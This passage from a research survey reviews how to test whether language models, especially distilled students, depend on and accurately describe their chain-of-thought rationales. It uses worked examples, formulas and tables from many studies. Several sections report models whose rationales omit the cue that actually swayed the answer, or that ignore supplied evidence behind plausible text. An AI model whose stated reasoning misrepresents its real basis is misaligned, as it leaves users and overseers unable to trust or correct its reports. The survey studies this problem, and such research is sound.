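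*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes using such measures as training objectives. One measure builds a new prompt from the factors the model cited as decisive in its rationale, and checks whether the model's behaviour on that prompt matches. Training on this could make rationales more informative. But developers would then need other tests to judge the result, and a blind student could still meet the objective, because the objective compares only outputs.

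### Reasons or only the conclusion?

The hardest alternative to exclude is that the student copies the rationale's conclusion, as Paul and colleagues saw ordinary students do on multiple-choice questions. In any test that changes the conclusion along with the reasons, a student that only copies the conclusion will appear to depend on the reasons.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines this problem in models that choose movements from visual input. Replacing the rationale while holding the images, instructions and parameters fixed changed the models' decisions. A model might just copy a phrase like "turn right" from the inserted text, so a further test kept the rationale plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion. This test doesn't rule out copying, because a model that copies the conclusion will also copy a reversed one.

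The edit has to go the other way: one removes the conclusion and changes an earlier step. Suppose a student writes "Picking strawberries means hours of stooping. Stooping hurts a bad back. So the answer is no." The table shows four versions of this text and what three kinds of student would answer:

| Text given to the student | Uses the reasons | Copies the conclusion | Ignores the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
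| Picking strawberries means hours of stooping. Stooping hurts a bad back. | "no" | "no", from the question | "no" |
| Picking strawberries means hours of gentle stretching. Gentle stretching eases a bad back. | "yes" | "no", from the question | "no" |
| Picking strawberries means hours of bending down. Bending down hurts a bad back. | "no" | "no", from the question | "no" |
| Picking strawberries means hours of stooping. Stooping hurts a bad back. So the answer is yes. | unclear | "yes" | "no" |

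Only the student that uses the reasons changes its answer when the reasons about stretching replace the original ones. The version about bending down is a control, because it changes the words but not the meaning. If it changes answers as often as the version about stretching does, the student is reacting to the change in wording. Reversing the conclusion directly identifies a student that copies it, but it is unclear how a student that uses the reasons should answer, because the text then contradicts itself.

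In this test, another model or a person should confirm that the edited reasons still lead to the intended answer once the conclusion is removed. "Eases a bad back" is also close to a verdict, so a stricter version would change only the first sentence and leave the student to connect it with the next. Questions with several options are better than yes/no questions, where a student that guesses has an even chance of giving the intended answer. A student may also reasonably disregard an edited premise that contradicts facts it has learned. Using invented plants and places would avoid this.

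Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a test much like this on Alibaba's small Qwen3 models. Each prompt listed facts about invented names, in the form "the r of X is Y", and the model had to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the name in one step, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They arranged the facts so that every replacement led to a known, different answer, and counted only switches to exactly that answer.

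The four-billion-parameter model switched to the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Some of these switches could be copying, since the edits included the last step of each chain, which states the answer. But there were at most 224 such cases, one for each usable problem. Even if the model switched in all of them, it must have switched in at least 84% of the rest, where copying the edited name would not have given the predicted answer. So a current small model does use its intermediate steps on this task. But a task with invented names is about the most favourable case for dependence, because nothing in a model's training links those names to an answer. On the strawberry question, a student may already associate the question with an answer.

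Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also compared text editing with activation patching, which changes the model's internal state but not the text. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer, from a run in which a step had produced a different name. They then inserted these into the original run at the words where the model stated that step. At their main layer, the eighth of 36, this switched the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activations at a random position.

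On matched cases, 111 answers switched only under text editing and 14 only under patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful models are. But part of the gap probably comes from the limits of patching. Patching the underlying fact in the prompt should give the highest switch rate the method can achieve, yet it switched only 83% of answers, fewer than text editing did. Also, when a step is patched at the eighth layer, the layers below still process the original step. Text editing directly tests dependence in the sense used here, because it changes the rationale itself. Patching tests whether the model's internal representation of a step carries its content to the answer.

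Model size made a large difference. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, patching switched 54.8% of answers overall, falling from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. If this pattern carried over to distilled students, the smallest ones would be the most likely to write long rationales that they only partly use, but two models of one family tested on one artificial task are weak evidence for that.

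### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that none of the usual tests measures faithfulness. The tests alter a model's input and compare its outputs, but faithfulness concerns whether an explanation matches the process inside the model. A model could produce its answers and explanations through different internal processes, and they could still be consistent with each other. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they don't know what the process was. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that the tests measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

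To support this, they ran eight existing tests and one of their own on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For LLaMA-2-7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2 almost never changed its answer, whatever they did to the input. It scored 0% on the three tests that count an unchanged answer as a failure, since damaging the rationale had no effect, and 100% on the two that count it as a success, since a biased hint or a harmless rewording had no effect.

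*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) used two newer faithfulness metrics to select explanations for prompts. The metrics disagreed substantially, and the choice of metric affected which explanations went into the prompts and how much they helped.

Parcalabescu and Frank are right about faithfulness, but their argument has less force against claims of dependence. If the answer changes to match a replaced rationale while the question stays fixed, the text caused the change, and we can know this without looking inside the model. Their claim that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness is also doubtful for some of the tests. A model that corrects a mistake inserted into its rationale fails one of these tests because its answer stays the same, even though its original rationale may have been accurate. They themselves point out that this test assumes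 the model needed its rationale.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, comes somewhat closer to the model's workings. It estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each word of the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many subsets of the other words. If $\phi_j$ is the contribution of word *j* to one output token, its share is

$$\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

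CC-SHAP averages these shares over the tokens of the answer, does the same for the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity of the two results. A score near 1 means that the same words in the question drove both. This is a sensible thing to want from an explanation, but the score can't detect whether the answer depends on the explanation. If "back pain" and "picking" produce the passage about stooping and, separately, the answer "no", the contributions match and the score is high because the question is a common cause of both, as with the blind student.

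### Tests that try to look further in

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a way to test the metrics themselves by building pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. They edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both answer "no". The explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good metric $\mathcal{F}$ should score the faithful explanation $u$ above the unfaithful one $v$, and its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does:

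$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(u) > \mathcal{F}(v)\big].$$

They tested seven metrics, including simulatability, on two models with seven to nine billion parameters, and all seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Simulatability often fails because statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and "London is the capital of France" both lead a simulator to predict "no", so they should usually get the same score. As printed, the formula counts a tie as a failure, which may partly explain why metrics with continuous scores did better than those that only give a yes or no.

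This test also has limits. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they used explanations that the models had not written. A metric might do better on a model's own explanations. The models in each pair also differ in what they treat as true, not in whether they read their rationales, so a metric could pass the test and still fail to detect a student that ignores its rationale.

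Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, respond to the objection by changing the model's parameters instead of its text. They train the model to forget the information in one reasoning step, such as that stooping hurts a bad back, and check whether its answer changes. The answer frequently changed in experiments with four models and four multiple-choice datasets. The rationales the models wrote afterwards also supported different answers. The steps that mattered most by this test often weren't the ones people found plausible.

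*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) explains that the model answers without a rationale in this test, so the test measures whether the model uses the facts mentioned in the rationale when it answers directly. A student that ignores its written rationale could therefore pass. If the student answers "no" because it has learned that stooping hurts a bad back, a rationale about stooping accurately explains its answer, even though the written words had no effect. This is a sensible kind of faithfulness, but a developer who wants to correct the student by editing its rationale needs the answer to depend on what the rationale says.

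The test also applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without its rationale. It therefore excludes every case where writing the rationale changed the answer, and those are the cases where the answer is most likely to depend on the rationale.

Under the original test, a rationale counts as faithful if the answer changes when the model forgets at least one of its steps. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) instead measures the share of steps that change the answer when forgotten. A rationale with one such step out of four would score 1 under the original test and 0.25 under the new one. The share is more informative because a single relevant fact in a long rationale is little evidence about the other steps.

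For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label over 1,000 rationales from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, the specialists relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 after discussion. This shows that they recognised the same signs, but it doesn't establish that those signs reveal what caused the answer. The reader and the blind student write identical text, so any method based only on the text must give both the same label. These labels are therefore better suited to evaluating consistency.

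### Rationales that influence an answer but misdescribe its cause

A rationale can influence an answer and still misrepresent what caused it. In 2025, Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied influence and accurate description in the same models and found that one sometimes occurs without the other.

To measure influence, they recorded how confident a model was in its eventual answer before it wrote any reasoning and after each step. They tested three instruction-tuned models, two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and three students distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The tests used StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, along with law-school admission questions, short mysteries and graduate-level science questions.

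The distilled students relied on their rationales the most, changing their initial answer in 65% of cases. The models trained by reinforcement learning did so in only 24%, about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones. The distilled students were also much less certain at the start, and many of their changes corrected mistakes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that these students learned procedures from the teacher's long rationales and didn't receive the later training on human preferences that might have weakened their reliance on rationales.

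The distilled students' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the rationale, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the student needed the whole rationale. But confidence would also rise this way if the last step stated the answer and the student copied it. Deleting the conclusion and measuring confidence again would help distinguish these explanations.

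A student's answer can depend on its rationale even if the rationale doesn't accurately describe what influenced the answer. For example, the two smaller distilled students often wrote rationales that raised their confidence in an answer suggested by a professor's opinion but didn't mention that opinion. Editing such a rationale might well change the answer, so the student could pass a test of dependence despite the omission.

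The reverse also occurred. QwQ-32B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes acknowledged the cue in its rationale while its confidence stayed high and almost constant. The suggested answer was apparently fixed before the model began to write, so the rationale correctly named an influence on the answer but had little effect on it. Naming one cue is far from a complete account of the model's reasoning, but it is enough to show that sensitivity to edits isn't a reliable sign that a rationale describes that reasoning accurately.

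Omitting a cue doesn't prove that a rationale is unfaithful either. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model can't be expected to mention a cue it doesn't recognise as one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a rationale can be faithful without naming the cue. A professor's remark might prompt a student model to think of a good reason for "no", and that reason might then lead it to answer "no". A rationale that gives only the reason would be incomplete but true.

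## Does following the rationale make a student's reasoning correct?

A student can follow its rationale and still answer wrongly, because the rationale may be false. Suppose two students are asked whether picking strawberries would help a bad back, and both write that it is gentle exercise and that gentle exercise eases a bad back. The student that follows this rationale answers "yes", which is wrong. The other gets the question right by using a shortcut, answering "no" because the question pairs an ailment with a chore.

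A student that always follows its rationales is only as accurate as they are. If 70% of them lead to the gold answer, it scores 70%. If the shortcut would have given the right answer 75% of the time, learning to follow its rationales lowers the student's accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Whether a rationale is true is also separate from whether it uses the evidence given. Suppose the prompt includes a note that the farm grows its strawberries on waist-high tables. A rationale about hours of stooping may be true of most farms, and the answer "no" follows from it, but it doesn't take the note into account. If the note is wrong and the plants grow on the ground, a rationale based on the note uses the evidence but is false.

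### False statements in counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual rationale leads to a wrong answer, so it must contain a false statement or a bad inference. SCOTT trains the student on one such rationale for every question.

The counterfactual loss limits the damage from a false rationale because it covers only the answer, so it doesn't directly train the student to write that picking strawberries is gentle exercise. The student learns something closer to "if picking is gentle exercise that eases a bad back, the answer is yes", which is reasonable even though the premise is false. But the same parameters produce both rationales and answers, so training on the answer may still change which rationales the student writes.

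The factual examples are a more direct source of false statements, because their loss covers every token of the rationale. Some of the teacher's rationales for gold answers were false. For example, a single large pickle can contain more sodium than the figure for a dozen in the pickle rationale. Wang and colleagues didn't ask their annotators whether the rationales were true, and the new information a rationale adds can be false.

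Wang and colleagues don't measure factual accuracy for the students either, so their results can't show whether counterfactual pairs make a student's rationales more or less true. CoPeD's soundness score wouldn't show this, because a false statement can support the gold answer. Two studies from 2026 measured truth and the use of evidence in distilled students, but neither trained students on counterfactual rationales.

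### Better answers, less accurate steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different team from RORA's, tested whether distillation makes a student's medical reasoning more factual as well as improving its answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rationales that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for training questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam. They compared its responses to 1,273 test questions before and after fine-tuning.

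The student's answers improved on all the usual measures. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with greedy decoding, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 sampled answers. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with expected calibration error (the average gap between the two) falling from 0.096 to 0.034.

To check the reasoning, the researchers split one rationale per question into steps and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, label each step as correct, wrong or uncertain. They gave Kimi the question, the correct answer and one step, and told it to ignore tone and judge only the facts. Excluding the uncertain steps (about 9% of the total), the student's share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's share was 17.3%, so copying the teacher's mistakes can't explain most of the student's.

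The model's rationales contained wrong steps even when its answers were correct. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers who keep only rationales with correct answers, as the standard recipe does, could therefore keep many false statements.

The increase persisted when Jiang, Peng and colleagues changed how the steps were judged. When Kimi judged them without being given the correct answer, the share of wrong steps rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. They also swapped the two models' styles, rewriting the original model's steps as fluent prose and the distilled model's as a numbered outline. After the swap, 47.7% of the distilled model's steps were wrong, compared with 26.1% of the original model's.

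The size of the increase is less certain. Two smaller judge models also found more errors after distillation, but they marked between 52% and 76% of steps as uncertain. Counting those steps as correct shrinks the increase to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for the other. A clinical expert also labelled 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher. If the sample had about 50 steps from each source, the 13-point rise is about 1.4 standard errors, so the expert's labels support the result but don't establish it on their own.

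Jiang, Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with other students and tests. Accuracy comes from a majority vote in some rows and a single answer in others, so only the changes within a row are comparable:

| Student | Test | Accuracy (%) | Wrong steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 74.7 → 84.4 | 30.6 → 50.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, weaker teacher | MedQA | 74.7 → 78.8 | 30.6 → 41.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | MedQA | 78.9 → 86.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
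| Qwen3-32B | MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA (medical) | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

They suggest that a capable student can learn to write like an expert without learning the facts, especially when a short answer leaves most of the claims in the rationale unchecked. Mistral-7B, by contrast, knew so little at the start that distillation taught it some medicine. This explanation fits the table, but they didn't test it directly. They treat mathematics as an exception, yet on GSM8K a separately distilled student's share of wrong steps also rose, from 6.7% to 11.3%.

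Most of the improvement on MedQA came from questions that the original model had nearly got right. Distillation corrected the majority vote on 159 questions and made it wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the correct option was already the original model's second most common answer. Shifting a few votes from one option to another can correct the majority vote on such a question without any improvement in the reasoning.

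The audit measured whether the steps were factual, not whether they influenced the answer. Jiang, Peng and colleagues also checked how early each model settled on an answer by asking for one after every step. Before any reasoning, the original model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the distilled model. During the rationale, this probability fell to an average low of 0.69 for the original model and 0.49 for the distilled one. Distillation may therefore have made the answers depend more on the rationales while making the rationales less accurate. Only editing the rationales would confirm that the answers depend more on them, but the results show why dependence and accuracy need separate tests.

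### Better answers, weaker response to the evidence

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, studied questions about scientific papers, with the text of the paper in the prompt. Their main students learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its token probabilities at every position. For a question and document *x* and a student's text *y*, the loss is the average of

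$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's differ from the teacher's.

To test whether students used the paper, Xu and colleagues changed one fact that determined the answer, for example from an improvement of 4.2 points to one of 2.4. They updated every passage that relied on that fact and left the rest alone. Each model then answered the same question from both versions. The researchers call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original paper and gives the same answer from the edited one.

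The table shows results in percent for Qwen3-4B on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers on language processing. The teacher was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and the last column is the share of relevant claims in the student's response that the paper supports:

| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Bypass | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
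| Before distillation | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's rationales with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| On-policy distillation with paired documents | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 | 65.4 |

On-policy distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 5.3. Ordinary training on the teacher's rationales changed accuracy in the same directions, but by less, so the problem isn't specific to on-policy distillation. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions from peer reviews, on-policy distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 2.1 points and lowered it on the edited ones by 2.6.

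After distillation, accuracy rose almost as much on paraphrased papers as on the originals, so the students had not simply become worse at handling altered text. But when Xu and colleagues deleted the evidence, the student correctly answered that the paper was insufficient in only 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0%.

Bypass increased most on questions where the student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. It rose from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter where it was weakest. This resembles the shortcut that worried Wang and colleagues, except that the student bypasses a document instead of its own rationale.

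A student that ignores the edited paper may still give a true answer, because the edit is invented and the original answer is still correct for the published paper. The test measures whether the answer is based on the supplied evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a student that follows its evidence will also follow false evidence.

The test also can't show where the document's influence was lost. A student might write a rationale that ignores the edit and then follow it, or it might mention the edited fact and still give the old answer. The drop in supported claims suggests that the rationales are at least part of the problem, but Xu and colleagues edited only the documents, so their test doesn't show whether changing a rationale would change the answer.

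The remedy in the last row of the table resembles SCOTT's pairs, with the document taking the place of the rationale. Each training question comes with two documents that support different answers. Besides the distillation loss on both, the student incurs a penalty for each document *x* with supported answer *a* and other answer *a′*:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - s(a \mid x) + s(a' \mid x)\big).$$

*s* is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and *m* is a margin of 0.2. If the supported answer scores −0.5 and the other −0.6, the penalty is 0.1. Xu and colleagues prove that a student that ignores the document can't have an average answer loss below ln 2 on such a pair, the same limit that applies to SCOTT's pairs without tags.

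Paired training recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on edited papers, though the student still did worse on them than before distillation. When Xu and colleagues used the paired documents without the penalty, the student gave up the old answer more often without finding the new one. Bypass fell to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was only 38.5%.

### What accuracy reveals about reasoning

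Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling the training rationales hardly reduced the accuracy of answer-first students. They also shortened the rationales from about 36 tokens on average to the 15 that most affected the answer according to integrated gradients, which RORA also uses to find giveaway words. Answer-first students trained on these fragments scored higher than those trained on full rationales in seven of nine model-dataset pairs. For GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 71.3% with the fragments, 71.2% with the fragments shuffled and 70.9% with the full rationales.

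The choice of words still mattered. When Wadhwa and colleagues instead added the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer, GPT-2 scored 63.8%, about the same as without rationales. The useful part of a rationale seems to be a few words that connect the question to the answer, as "stooping" does for the strawberry question, so a student can benefit without learning an argument.

The finding doesn't directly apply to SCOTT, whose students write the rationale first. When the rationale came first, all nine students trained on shuffled rationales did worse than students trained without rationales. With 60% of the tokens masked, rationale-first training also fell below that baseline, while answer-first training still improved accuracy.

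Later experiments suggest that even a rationale-first student may not need correct rationales, as long as they are well formed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained students on short rationales that named the type of question and quoted a fact from the accompanying text. Both parts were right in one version and wrong in a second, which still gave the correct final answer. The second version reverses SCOTT's counterfactual training, because it trains the student to give the right answer after a wrong rationale.

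Accuracy in percent varied by dataset:

| Student | Dataset | No rationale | Correct rationale | Wrong rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA (overlapping events) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO (search queries) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
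| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI (simple stories) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on wrong rationales did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. The contrast between the two kinds of rationale was weaker than the design suggests, because on CoTemp QA the Qwen student trained on wrong facts still quoted the relevant fact in 57% of test cases. Still, the results show that a student can learn to give right answers after rationales that don't support them.

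In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found something similar in models with half a billion parameters that they trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each model wrote out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving the path. Models trained on search steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both did much better than models trained on paths alone. Shuffling words may have done so much more harm in Wadhwa and colleagues' rationale-first students because search steps from another maze are still orderly text that a model can learn to produce, while shuffled words are not.

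In mathematics, the content of the rationale matters more. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports results for three small students on GSM8K. They scored 30.1% to 74.9% after training on the teacher's original reasoning, 5.9% to 13.6% after training on reasoning rewritten to hinder distillation, and 4.2% to 6.1% after training on final answers alone. Lee and colleagues' result on rationales written with the answer visible also shows that how a teacher reasons can greatly affect a student in mathematics.

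How strongly accuracy indicates reasoning depends on the task. If a model can rarely solve a problem without writing out the calculation, a large gain in accuracy from writing it out suggests that the model uses what it writes. On a commonsense question with fixed options, the same gain could come from a few words associated with one of the options. Accuracy doesn't show that the individual steps are true in either case.

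### Why consistency is still useful

When a consistent student gives a wrong answer, its rationale contains the false premise or bad inference that led to it, so a reader can correct the mistake and rerun the student from that point. A shortcut student may give a right answer with a false rationale, which may lead the reader to reject the answer.

Consistency could make a less accurate student more useful. Suppose the consistent student gets 70 of 100 questions right, with all its errors coming from false rationales, and the shortcut student gets 75 right. A reviewer can put the consistent student ahead by correcting more than 5 of its 30 false rationales, provided they don't spoil any good ones. If they wrongly change 5% of the 70 good rationales, they lose 3.5 right answers and need to fix at least 9 false ones. With these invented numbers, consistency helps only if reviewers are reasonably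 good at telling true steps from false ones.

The medical audit gives some reason for doubt, because many more steps were wrong after distillation while the overall amount of cautious wording barely changed. Cautiously worded steps were more likely to be wrong, but a reader who relied on tone would have had little warning of the increase in errors.

Wang and colleagues' refinement test doesn't show what human reviewers could achieve, because nobody had to find an error in a student's text, decide how to fix it and check whether the student then answered correctly.

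Bhambri and colleagues involved users, but only to rate rationales. They divided 100 people into four groups and showed each group five examples of one type of rationale. People found the short, correct rationales easiest to follow, with average ratings of 4.6 to 4.9 out of 5, and gave DeepSeek-R1's long ones 3.3 to 3.5. Yet training on R1's text produced the most accurate students in most comparisons. The participants also rated how well a rationale helped them understand the model's conclusion, but these ratings don't measure whether they understood it correctly.

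Neither experiment tested whether people make better decisions with a consistent student than with an inconsistent one. Consistency could make their decisions worse. A consistent student that starts from a false premise gives the reader a coherent argument for the wrong answer, without the contradiction that might have alerted them to the error.
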